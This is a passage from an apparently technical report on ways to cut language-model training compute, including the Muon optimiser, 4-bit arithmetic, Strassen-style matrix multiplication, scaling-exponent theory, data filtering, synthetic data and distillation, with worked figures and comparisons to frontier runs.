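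The saving is in the cost of running the model. Engdahl and colleagues compare BDH-CQ with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 34.2 per cent in its low-effort setting at $0.04 per puzzle. That is 57 times BDH-CQ's cost per puzzle, or 11 times after OpenAI cut its price in July 2026. But the figure for BDH-CQ covers only the rental of a chip for 0.85 seconds, while OpenAI's is a retail price for a model that can also write software and answer legal questions. A smaller gap would remain if both figures covered only hardware, but nobody outside OpenAI knows its size.

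The team also made new puzzles to see where the model fails. The model extended lines and copied shapes without mistakes at every size tested. It could usually sort up to five bars by height, but when the examples had at most four bars, it sorted eight correctly in only one of 24 puzzles. When the examples included a case with eight bars, it got 13 of 24 right. The model therefore had trouble both extending a rule beyond the examples and carrying out a longer procedure.

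Outside testers from the Bielik AI project and New York University reproduced the main score, but they are co-authors of the paper and did not have access to the model's weights. Pathway keeps the exact design and training recipe secret, so other researchers cannot calculate how much compute training took, or train a Transformer on the same puzzles to see how much of the result comes from the architecture.

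## Mathematical advances in optimisation and arithmetic

Developers can also make training cheaper without changing the network's architecture. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, and a better one can reach the same loss with fewer tokens. Shorter number formats let a chip do more operations per second, and faster methods of matrix multiplication need fewer operations for the same product. Most measured gains are smaller than a factor of two. A better scaling exponent could save far more, but theory suggests that the exponent depends largely on the data.

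### How Adam and Muon update a model

Plain gradient descent changes each parameter by its gradient times the learning rate, η. This works poorly when some gradients are thousands of times larger than others, because a step that suits one parameter is far too large or too small for another. Adam, the standard optimiser for about a decade, keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient g and another of its square:

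m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η × m/(√v + ε) − ηλw

Here w is the parameter, β₁ and β₂ determine how quickly old gradients fade from the averages, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The last term, weight decay, pulls each parameter slightly towards zero, and the version of Adam that includes it is called AdamW. If a parameter's gradient is steady, m/√v is close to 1 or −1 whatever the gradient's size, so the parameter moves by about η at each step. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m stays near zero and the parameter hardly moves.

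AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, although most parameters belong to matrices and work together. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, introduced an optimiser of the same name that updates a whole matrix at once. It adds up recent gradients in a matrix M, the momentum. Any matrix can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold a set of independent directions and Σ holds the strength of each. A few directions usually have most of the strength, so an update proportional to M would mostly repeat the same few changes. Muon sets all the strengths to about 1, which gives a matrix O ≈ UVᵀ, and then updates the weights W:

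W ← W − η(0.2 × √max(A, B) × O + λW)

A and B are the numbers of rows and columns. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) added the weight decay and the square-root factor. The factor makes updates about as large as AdamW's for matrices of every shape. AdamW still updates embeddings and other parameters outside the hidden layers' matrices.

Calculating U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon uses Newton–Schulz iteration. It divides M by its overall size, so that every strength is between 0 and 1, and then repeats this step five times:

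X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

Each step turns a strength x into 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵ and leaves the directions unchanged. For example, after five steps, strengths of 0.5 and 0.05 become 0.77 and 0.76. Liu's team found that ten steps gave a more exact result but not a better model.

The iteration uses only matrix multiplications, which chips do quickly. For a square matrix with d rows, five steps take about 30d³ FLOP, while training that matrix on a batch of B tokens takes 6d²B. The overhead is therefore 5d/B, or about 1 per cent for 8,192 rows and a batch of 4 million tokens.

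Muon belongs to a family of optimisers that approximate second-order methods, which use the curvature of the loss (how the gradient changes as the parameters change). A full curvature table for one 8,192 by 8,192 parameter matrix would have 4.5 × 10^15 entries. Shampoo, an older method, replaces it with two 8,192 by 8,192 tables, one for the rows and one for the columns. SOAP uses such tables to rotate the gradient into nearly independent coordinates, then applies Adam in those coordinates. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) shows that Shampoo and SOAP both reduce to Muon under simplifying assumptions. Muon needs less memory than AdamW, and SOAP needs much more.

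### Whether Muon's saving lasts as models grow

Liu's team, mostly at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trained models with 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters and concluded that Muon needs about 52 per cent of AdamW's training FLOP. The fitted losses were 2.608 × C^(−0.054) for AdamW and 2.506 × C^(−0.052) for Muon, with C in units of 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. AdamW's loss falls slightly faster with compute, so on these fits Muon's advantage shrinks as compute grows. At Grok 4's scale, Muon would need about 85 per cent of AdamW's compute. This is weak evidence of a decline, because the extrapolation covers six orders of magnitude and relies on exponents rounded to three decimal places, but the fits give no reason to expect the twofold saving to last.

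The team also trained a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters on 1.2 trillion tokens with each optimiser. Muon raised the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 29.3 to 37.2 per cent. It barely changed the MMLU score (60.2 to 60.4) and lowered the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 45.3 to 43.2.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that many claims of a twofold speedup came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied GPT-3 recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. They then tuned 11 optimisers separately on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as many tokens as the best optimisers, including Muon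 and SOAP, on the smallest models, but only about 1.1 times as many on the largest. From a fit to 16 runs, they predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for the decline. The best learning rate and weight decay change as a model gets wider, in a different way for each optimiser. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo kept a gain of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when the rules for scaling these settings accounted for this, but the gain soon vanished under the wrong rules. Wen's team predicted the settings for its largest models from smaller ones and checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW, so Muon's settings may have been worse.

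Small errors in tuning matter because loss changes slowly with compute. If loss falls as C^(−0.05), a 1 per cent difference in loss is equivalent to about a 20 per cent difference in compute. Qiu and colleagues point out that slightly wrong settings could easily cause a 2 per cent difference in loss, which would look like a 40 per cent difference in compute.

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test by Nvidia, which trained mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion parameters. The largest run used about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, more than 30 times as much as the largest run by Wen's team. Muon still reached a lower loss than AdamW, which counts against the prediction that it would fall behind at 7 billion parameters. On the largest model, Muon raised the average score on coding benchmarks from 59.0 to 63.5 but lowered the average on maths benchmarks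 from 84.0 to 80.8.

Muon's advantage was clearest with large batches. On the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon with batches of 50 million tokens reached a lower loss than AdamW with batches of 25 million. A developer could therefore train on the same data in half as many steps and, with twice as many chips, finish in about half the time. Batch size thus limits training speed less with Muon, even if the total FLOP stays the same.

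An optimiser that needs fewer tokens can still take longer to train a model. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on image-generating models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon had a lower loss after the same number of steps at every size, but its steps took longer, and AdamW reached the same intermediate losses sooner. In *When Does Muon Actually Win* (2026), a test on small models, Muon did better in every comparison with equal data, but AdamW did better on language when both had equal time. Muon's own calculations took more than half the training time there. Better software and larger batches can reduce that share to the 1 to 3 per cent that Liu's team reports.

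The gain is modest compared with the growth in compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a twofold saving equals about five months of growth, a 1.4-fold saving two and a half months, and a 1.1-fold saving three weeks. Some developers already benefit from this gain. Moonshot used a version of Muon for Kimi K2, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the other models trained with Muon.

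### Shorter numbers

Training traditionally uses 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. A circuit that multiplies two numbers has to combine every significant digit of one with every significant digit of the other, so shorter numbers need much smaller circuits, and more of them fit on a chip. Shorter numbers also take up fewer bytes, so the chip spends less time waiting for memory. The peak speed of Nvidia's B200 chip is about four times as high for 4-bit numbers as for 16-bit numbers. A run that needs 10^28 FLOP by the 6ND rule still needs 10^28 with shorter numbers, because each parameter takes part in the same multiplications and additions.

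Arithmetic in 4 bits is difficult because numbers must be rounded to one of a few values. The 4-bit format in Nvidia's NVFP4 method can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. NVFP4 therefore divides numbers into blocks of 16 and stores a scale for each block, so that even a block of very small numbers can be spread across the whole range.

Eight-bit training works at large scale. DeepSeek used it for most of the matrix multiplications in training DeepSeek-V3. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports a 4-bit run with 12 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, or about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Its loss stayed close to that of an 8-bit run, though a small gap opened late in training. The 4-bit run used more compute than Chinchilla's training run but only about 1/700 as much as Grok 4's.

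The speed-up in practice can be far below fourfold. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a model with 4 billion parameters that used NVFP4 for its first 4.5 trillion tokens and trained only about 20 per cent faster than with 16-bit numbers. The developers used 4-bit numbers only in the matrix multiplications of certain layers. They kept the model's weights in 16 bits, and the optimiser's averages and the sums of gradients in 32. Training would be 20 per cent faster if the work that ran four times as fast had originally taken 22 per cent of the time. Even if that work then took no time at all, training would be only 1.29 times as fast. Matrix multiplication takes a larger share of the time in larger models, so they should gain more.

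Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found a way to include rounding in scaling laws. A model trained with shorter numbers performs as if it had fewer parameters. For weights with P bits, the effective number is

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ)),

where γ is a constant that researchers fit to experiments. If γ were 2.5, the effective number would be 99.8 per cent of N at 16 bits, 96 per cent at 8 bits and 80 per cent at 4 bits. A 4-bit model would need 1.25 times as many parameters to make up for the rounding, and so 1.25 times the FLOP for the same tokens. On hardware that really ran four times as fast, training would still take less than a third of the time. Kumar and colleagues accordingly suggest that the best use of a compute budget may be a larger model with lower precision.

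The best number of bits per value depends on the training method. *QuEST* (2025) reports stable training with one-bit weights and activations (the intermediate results inside the network), but the best trade-off was at about four bits. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) also uses a formula in which each extra bit adds less to the effective size. But *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) finds that the formula from Kumar's team predicts low-precision results poorly, and that at low precision, training on more data eventually makes a model worse. With larger models or smaller blocks, it takes more data for this to happen. The gap that opened late in the 12-billion-parameter run might be an early sign of such a limit, but one run is not enough to tell.

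Using fewer bits per number can speed up training only so far, since no format can go below one bit. Going from 16 bits to 4 can make the arithmetic about four times faster, but a developer who already trains in 8 bits can gain only about a twofold speedup by moving to 4.

### Multiplying matrices with fewer operations

Most of the FLOP in training go to matrix multiplication. The ordinary way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

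M₁ = (A₁₁ + A₂₂)(B₁₁ + B₂₂)

M₂ = (A₂₁ + A₂₂)B₁₁

M₃ = A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂)

M₄ = A₂₂(B₂₁ − B₁₁)

M₅ = (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂

M₆ = (A₂₁ − A₁₁)(B₁₁ + B₁₂)

M₇ = (A₁₂ − A₂₂)(B₂₁ + B₂₂)

The first row of the product is then M₁ + M₄ − M₅ + M₇ and M₃ + M₅, and the second row is M₂ + M₄ and M₁ − M₂ + M₃ + M₆. For example, if A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), then M₁ to M₇ are 65, 35, −2, 8, 24, 22 and −30. The first entry is 65 + 8 − 24 − 30 = 19, which matches the ordinary calculation, 1 × 5 + 2 × 7.

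The entries can themselves be blocks of numbers, so the same trick can be used to compute each of the seven products. Each level of recursion removes 12.5 per cent of the remaining multiplications. For large matrices with n rows, the number of operations grows as n^2.807 instead of n³. With 8,192 rows, 13 levels would cut the multiplications by a factor of 5.7.

Few training programs use even one level, mainly because of the additions. Strassen's method needs 18 additions of blocks, and chips are slow at these because each number has to come from memory for a single operation. One level on matrices with n rows saves about n³/4 operations. With 16-bit numbers, the additions move about 27n² bytes to and from memory, and an H100 could do roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. The method therefore saves time only if

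n³/4 > 300 × 27n²,

which means n has to be more than about 32,000. GPT-3's width is 12,288. Careful programming can merge some additions with the multiplications and lower that threshold, but chips also have special circuits for the ordinary method. Short number formats create another problem. The sum of 4 and 6 is already too large for the 4-bit format, so each addition would require more bits or more rounding.

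Mathematicians have lowered the best proven exponent for matrix multiplication to about 2.371, but the methods that achieve it have such large constant factors that they would save work only on matrices far too big for any computer.

### AlphaEvolve

AI systems now search for better methods of multiplication. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. A language model modifies the better programs, another program scores the results, and the cycle repeats. In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Two levels of Strassen's method take 7 × 7 = 49, and according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), nobody had improved on that for general number systems since 1969. When the new method is applied recursively to n-by-n matrices, the number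 of operations grows as n^2.792 instead of n^2.807.

This is a mathematical advance, but it uses only 2 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's method and has the same practical problems. A version also exists for real numbers, which language models use.

Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made one of Gemini's matrix-multiplication routines 23 per cent faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large multiplications into pieces that suit the chip, without changing the number of operations. One per cent of a run the size of Grok 4's is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as all of Llama 3 70B's training, but a saving of that size would barely affect a forecast of when AGI becomes affordable.

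### What a better exponent would be worth

Better optimisers and lower-precision arithmetic seem to reduce training compute by roughly the same factor at every scale, or by less as models grow. An improvement in the scaling exponent would reduce it by a factor that grows with scale.

Under the corrected Chinchilla law, the reducible loss, L − E, falls with training compute C as C^(−0.178) when a developer divides compute optimally between model size and data. The table compares constant savings with better exponents. It assumes that a method with a better exponent matches the current one at Chinchilla's scale. The last column uses the Direct Approach's target for transformative AI, which is about 1/35 of Chinchilla's reducible loss.

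| Method | FLOP to halve Chinchilla's reducible loss | FLOP to reduce it to 1/35 |
|---|---|---|
| Current law, exponent 0.178 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^32 |
| Same exponent, half the compute | 1.4 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^32 |
| Same exponent, a tenth of the compute | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^31 |
| Exponent 0.20 | 2 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^31 |
| Exponent 0.25 | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^29 |

For the nearer target, a constant tenfold saving reduces compute more than either improved exponent does. For the more distant target, raising the exponent to 0.20 saves about as much as the tenfold saving, and raising it to 0.25 cuts compute about 300-fold. An exponent of 0.25 starts to save more than the tenfold saving at the loss that current methods would reach with about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly four times Grok 4's compute. A better exponent therefore saves more than the tenfold saving only if AGI needs much more compute than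 today's largest runs.

### Where the exponent comes from

Whether anyone can improve the exponent depends on what determines it. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) derives it from the geometry of the data. A photograph has millions of pixels, but realistic photographs differ in far fewer ways, such as the position of an object or the direction of the light. If there are d such ways, a network with N parameters can divide this d-dimensional space into roughly N cells and fit a simple function in each. The width of a cell shrinks as N^(−1/d). If the function in each cell is linear, its error is proportional to the square of the width, and the loss is proportional to the square of the error, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d).

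With more dimensions, the same improvement takes many more parameters. Halving the width of the cells reduces the loss 16-fold whatever the value of d, but it takes 16 times as many cells when d is 4 and about 1,000 times as many when d is 10. Sharma and Kaplan tested the prediction by training networks to imitate other, randomly generated networks, which let them control d. They also tested it on image classifiers and small language models.

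*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri et al., 2021) places this result in a wider theory. If a developer holds the data fixed and makes the model very wide, the loss approaches a floor, and the remaining gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the width, whatever the data. At a fixed depth, the parameter count N grows as the square of the width, so the gap shrinks as 1/√N. The exponent does depend on the structure of the data when data are plentiful and model size is the limit, or when the model is large enough and the amount of data is the limit. Frontier training is closer to these last two cases, since developers keep increasing both model size and data.

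Models trained on other kinds of data have different exponents. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports a data exponent of about 0.54 for models of molecules, compared with 0.37 for language in the corrected Chinchilla law. The 4/d rule gives the chemical data about 7 dimensions and language about 11. But Kaplan's team measured an exponent of 0.076 for model size, using a fit without a minimum loss, which would give language 53 dimensions. The rule is therefore hard to test on text.

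*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains the exponent by how often a model needs each skill. It assumes that a network learns separate skills, such as closing a bracket or continuing a numbered list, and learns the most useful first. A model that has learned the first n skills still makes mistakes on the rest. If the kth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1 + α)), the total frequency of the rest is roughly proportional to n^(−α). If the number of skills also grows in proportion to the number of parameters, this gives the usual scaling law for model size. With α at the Chinchilla value of 0.348, a model has to learn about seven times as many skills to halve the remaining loss, because most of the additional skills are rare and each reduces the loss only slightly.

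The team grouped a language model's predictions into skills and tentatively found that their frequencies roughly followed the expected pattern. The simplest version of the theory fits data scaling less well. It assumes that a model must see a skill a certain number of times to learn it, which implies a data exponent of α/(1 + α), or 0.26, compared with the corrected Chinchilla value of 0.37.

According to both theories, a better optimiser or a faster way to multiply matrices would not change the exponent. In the experiments, LSTMs and Transformers had different exponents on the same text, which suggests that the data are not the whole explanation. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review, counts at least three competing explanations and concludes that researchers still understand the causes poorly.

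### Beating the power law by pruning data

If the exponent comes from the data, choosing the data better might improve it. In a random sample, most new examples repeat information the model has already learned, so each one improves the model less than the last. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher et al., 2022) shows that perfect pruning could in theory avoid this. A developer would rank all the examples by how much they improve the model and keep only the best, discarding a larger share as the collection grew. The error could then fall exponentially with the number of examples kept.

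With the Chinchilla data exponent, each halving of the data penalty takes about 6.6 times as many tokens, so ten halvings take about 170 million times as many. If the penalty instead fell exponentially with the number of tokens, each halving would take the same number of additional tokens, so ten halvings would take ten times as many additional tokens as one.

Sorscher and colleagues got better than power-law results with image classifiers on three standard datasets. They also compared ten ways of ranking examples on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and developed another that takes little compute, needs no labels and performs about as well as the best methods that use them.

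Data pruning keeps its advantage over the power law only by discarding most of the data, and the rankings used in practice fail at that point. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score each example separately generally work badly when they keep 30 per cent of the data or less, and so cannot beat the power law. A score can identify hard examples, but a set of only hard examples no longer represents the whole task. Pruning also still requires a large collection to choose from, and scoring that collection takes compute.

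## Better data as a substitute for compute

Developers can also reach a given score with less compute by changing what a model learns from. Filtering removes text the model would learn little from, so training takes fewer tokens. Synthetic data, text written by another model, can present the same facts in a form that is easier to learn from. Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which carry more information per token than plain text. For a model of fixed size, halving the tokens halves the training compute. But synthetic data and distillation both require an already trained model, and a claimed saving can be much smaller once that model's compute is included.

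### Filtering web text

Much of the text for pre-training comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) extracted 240 trillion tokens from it and set up a test in which researchers change the data while the model and training recipe stay fixed. Their best dataset kept 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2 per cent of the total. They used simple rules to remove spam and other junk, then removed near-duplicates. Finally, they used a small classifier to select the pages most similar to examples of good text, such as explanations from Reddit. Human judgements of quality were of little use for choosing pages.

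A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of filtered text, scored 64 per cent on MMLU. Llama 3 8B scored 66 per cent with 6.6 times the compute, and the two models performed about equally well across 53 tasks. This comparison probably overstates how much compute filtering saves, because Llama 3 8B was trained on far more text than is compute-efficient for its size. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, increasing the training data from 2.6 to 15 trillion tokens lowers the loss by only about 0.03 nats.

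*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives a cleaner comparison, based on more than 500 models trained with similar budgets on different datasets. Its filter ranks web pages by their similarity to practice questions from benchmarks, excluding the test questions. On one pool of web text, this reduced the compute needed for a given score 4.7-fold compared with no further filtering, and 1.8-fold compared with the filter from Li's team, which implies that the older filter reduced it about 2.6-fold. The pool had already been filtered with simple rules, so the reduction compared with raw web pages could be larger.

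The saving depends heavily on the benchmark. On another data pool, it ranged from 1.8-fold for working out what a pronoun refers to, to 10.4-fold for easy science questions. On 39 benchmarks that the filter had not targeted, the model averaged 44.2, below the 46.3 of a model trained with the older filter. Part of the saving therefore came from specializing the model in the tasks the researchers measured. AGI would have to do nearly all cognitive work, so this kind of filtering would probably save less compute for AGI.

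Filtering may also save less compute as training runs grow. The same study found that the best share of text to keep rises from 3 per cent at 10^20 FLOP to a predicted 30 per cent at 10^23. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) tested a similar kind of filter and found no clear trend after allowing for noise. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) go furthest in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, claiming that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

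Researchers trained models repeatedly on random samples of Common Crawl, with 670 million to 10 billion tokens in each. On the smallest sample, the unfiltered text gave the worst results at low compute, but beat all five filtered versions once the model was large enough and had trained for long enough. Adding web pages with their words shuffled into random order made the smallest models worse but improved larger ones, perhaps because words that belong together still appeared on the same page.

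Mohri and colleagues predict that training on all 240 trillion tokens would beat training on a moderately filtered version at about 10^30 FLOP, 2,000 times Grok 4's training compute. The prediction extrapolates to 24,000 times as much text as their largest sample. If it is roughly right, filtering that saves compute today would save none at the scale many estimates give for AGI.

### Data compared with model design

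An experiment published in September 2026 measured the separate contributions of data and model design to pre-training. The researchers took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of them with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, with changes to the optimiser, normalisation and the way the model represents word order. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection chosen by a trained classifier.

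At 10^19 FLOP, the newest dataset reduced the compute needed for a given score 12.0-fold, while the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. These figures are close to Byrnes's guess that better data reduced compute 8-fold and better learning methods 5-fold between GPT-2 and nanochat.

The two improvements had mostly independent effects on scores. In a grid of all 49 combinations, adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and each dataset explained 88 per cent of the variation, and the rest was noise or interaction between the two. The savings in compute overlapped more. Upgrading both together saved 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate savings of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold gives 44-fold. This can happen even when the gains in score add up, if each doubling of compute raises the score by more than the one before.

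The researchers give several reasons not to apply the result directly to frontier models:

- The largest runs used about one fifty-millionth of Grok 4's compute, and small models may gain more from clean data because they have less room to store junk.
- The scores came from ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The Pile, a varied dataset that includes code and scientific papers, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks hardly test what it adds.
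- Many changes to model design make large runs stable or save memory, which small runs do not need.
- They tuned few of the training settings, which makes the gain from newer recipes especially uncertain.

The experiment also leaves out the two changes that made up most of the gain in Gundlach's reconstruction. Every recipe was a Transformer, so there was no gain from replacing LSTMs. The researchers looked for the best model size for each combination, so Kaplan's rule did not make any recipe less efficient. The result is therefore compatible with large gains from architecture before 2019, but it suggests that data mattered more than the later, smaller changes to the Transformer, at least at this scale.

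Some people who train language models had already argued that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Their example is Qwen3, which is much better than Llama 2 despite a very similar architecture. Qwen3's training data are closer to the tasks that benchmarks test, with large amounts of synthetic maths, code and questions. Llama 2 may still be better on obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody measures that. Data quality may not explain the whole difference, because Qwen3 also trained on more data and so used more compute for a given model size. The people who make this argument also treat reasoning training as an exception, although it too needs suitable problems.

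If this argument is right, steady algorithmic progress comes partly from preparing examples for one skill after another. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from. Such data can greatly reduce the compute needed to learn a particular skill, but a developer may have to repeat the work for the next one.

### Synthetic data

Developers usually make synthetic pre-training data by asking a model to rewrite web pages. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, generated more than a trillion tokens to find out which kinds of rewriting work best. Pages rewritten as tables, maths problems, question-and-answer lists or tutorials were better training data than carefully selected web text. A question-and-answer version of an encyclopedia page states the same facts as the original,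 but also gives a model trained on it practice in retrieving them.

*BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that 8-billion-parameter models learned 7.7 times faster from its rewritten text than from RedPajama, an open web dataset, and 2.7 times faster than from an earlier synthetic dataset. It also reports that careless rewriting can use a lot of compute yet add little, or even make the model worse.

The generator's compute can be estimated from its size. A generator with G parameters uses about 2G FLOP to read each token of the original page and 2G to write each token of the new one. If the two versions are the same length, each new token takes about 4G FLOP to make. Training a model with N parameters on that token once takes 6N. The ratio is therefore

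4G / 6N = 2G / 3N.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) used a generator with 7 billion parameters to make text for models with up to 3 billion. Making the text takes 1.6 times as much compute as one pass of training the largest of these models on it, but would take only 7% as much for a model with 70 billion parameters. Developers can also reduce the generation compute per model by training many models on the same text. Smaller generators may be good enough, since BeyondWeb found that a better rewriting model does not reliably produce better training data.

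*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) measured the whole process in chip-hours, including reinforcement learning to improve the data generator. Preparing the synthetic data took 26.7 per cent of the total for a model with 400 million parameters and 19.2 per cent for one with 1.1 billion. At the larger size, the method saves time only if training without synthetic data would take more than 1.24 times as long to reach the same result.

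### Distillation and the teacher's compute

In distillation, a smaller model, the student, learns to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The teacher gives a probability for every possible next word, which tells the student much more than ordinary text, where only the word that came next is shown. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a missing word after "the beginning of a beautiful". The teacher gives high probabilities to "day" and "life" and lower ones to "future", "story" and "world", so the student learns about all of these words from one sentence.

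DistilBERT has 40 per cent fewer parameters than its teacher, BERT, and keeps 97 per cent of BERT's score on a set of language tasks. Training took about 90 hours on eight V100 chips, or 720 chip-hours. Sanh and colleagues compare this with RoBERTa, which took 1,024 V100s for a day, or 24,576 chip-hours. This is the source of the claim that DistilBERT needed about 3 per cent of the original's training compute:

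720 / 24,576 = 2.9 per cent.

But DistilBERT's teacher was BERT, not RoBERTa, so the figure does not show the saving compared with BERT. DistilBERT also started with half of BERT's layers, and starting from random parameters instead lowered its average score by 3.7 points. DistilBERT therefore relied on BERT's training for both its initial parameters and the outputs it learned to imitate.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, count all the compute. With S for the student and T for the teacher, and the usual approximation of 2 FLOP per parameter in a forward pass, their formula becomes

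total FLOP = 6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T.

The terms are for training the student, running the teacher on the student's text, and training the teacher. The table shows the totals for a 7-billion-parameter student that learns from a Chinchilla-sized teacher on 140 billion tokens.

| Compute included | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 5.9 × 10^21 |
| Also running the teacher | 2.5 × 10^22 |
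| Also training the teacher | 6.1 × 10^23 |

The student's own training is only 1 per cent of the total. Leaving out the teacher's training makes sense if the teacher already exists or has other uses, but not if a developer has to build it for this one student.

Busbridge and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary training in models of up to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation did better when a teacher was already available and the student had limited compute, but ordinary training did at least as well with enough compute and data. When a teacher also had to be trained for just one student, and that training was counted, ordinary training always gave the lower loss. They also found that a stronger teacher can eventually make a student worse, because the student cannot imitate it well enough.

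With distillation, catching up with an existing model therefore takes much less compute than reaching a new capability. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that distillation also explains most of the fall in the compute needed to run models at a given level of performance. A student model can sometimes do better than its teacher, but these results give no reason to expect distillation to lower the compute needed for the first AGI.

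### Using more compute when data are scarce

Filtering and rewriting reduce the compute needed when text is plentiful, but when it is scarce, developers can use more compute to learn more from each token. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues expect this to become necessary because pre-training compute grows fourfold a year, while web text grows by only about 3 per cent.

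The simplest method is to train on the same text several times. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes a common formula for what the extra passes are worth:

D_eff = U × [1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))].

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant that determines how quickly repetition loses its value. If R* were 15, four passes would be worth 3.7 times as much as one pass, 40 passes would be worth 14.9 times as much, and no number of passes could be worth more than 16 times as much.

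Too many passes over the same data can make a model worse, because it starts to memorise its training text. Kim and colleagues saw this when they trained models on only 200 million tokens, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Stronger weight decay, which discourages memorisation, solved the problem. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Loss then fell steadily as models grew, towards a predicted minimum of 3.43 nats.

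The team got still better results with ensembles, which average the predictions of several models trained on the same text, each with a different random starting point and order of examples. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the predicted limit for a single model of any size. One explanation is that each model picks up different patterns in the text. The team estimated that combining ensembles, larger models, repeated passes and stronger weight decay could match the standard method's best possible loss with 5.17 times less data.

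An ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, each trained for 16 passes over 200 million tokens, uses about 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the same text would be used to train a single 10-million-parameter model, which would take 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP for one pass. The ensemble therefore uses nearly 4,000 times as much compute. Distilling the eight models into one kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement, which reduces the compute needed to run the result but not to train it. Even a fivefold gain in data efficiency is small compared with the advantage humans have over models.

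These methods are still improving. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) argues that existing rules for training on scarce data waste compute because they keep training settings fixed as models grow. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that adding rewritten versions of the same 200 million tokens lowered the loss on ordinary web text, so synthetic data helps with more than benchmarks that resemble it.

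### Whether data or compute will run out first

The amount of text available limits how large a pre-training run can usefully be. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run on D tokens takes 0.3 × D² FLOP. The table shows the largest efficient runs for different amounts of text. In the last column, four passes over the text count as four times as much new text, which slightly overstates their value.

| Text | Tokens | FLOP for one pass | FLOP for four passes |
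|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily filtered web text | 3.8 trillion | 4 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^25 |
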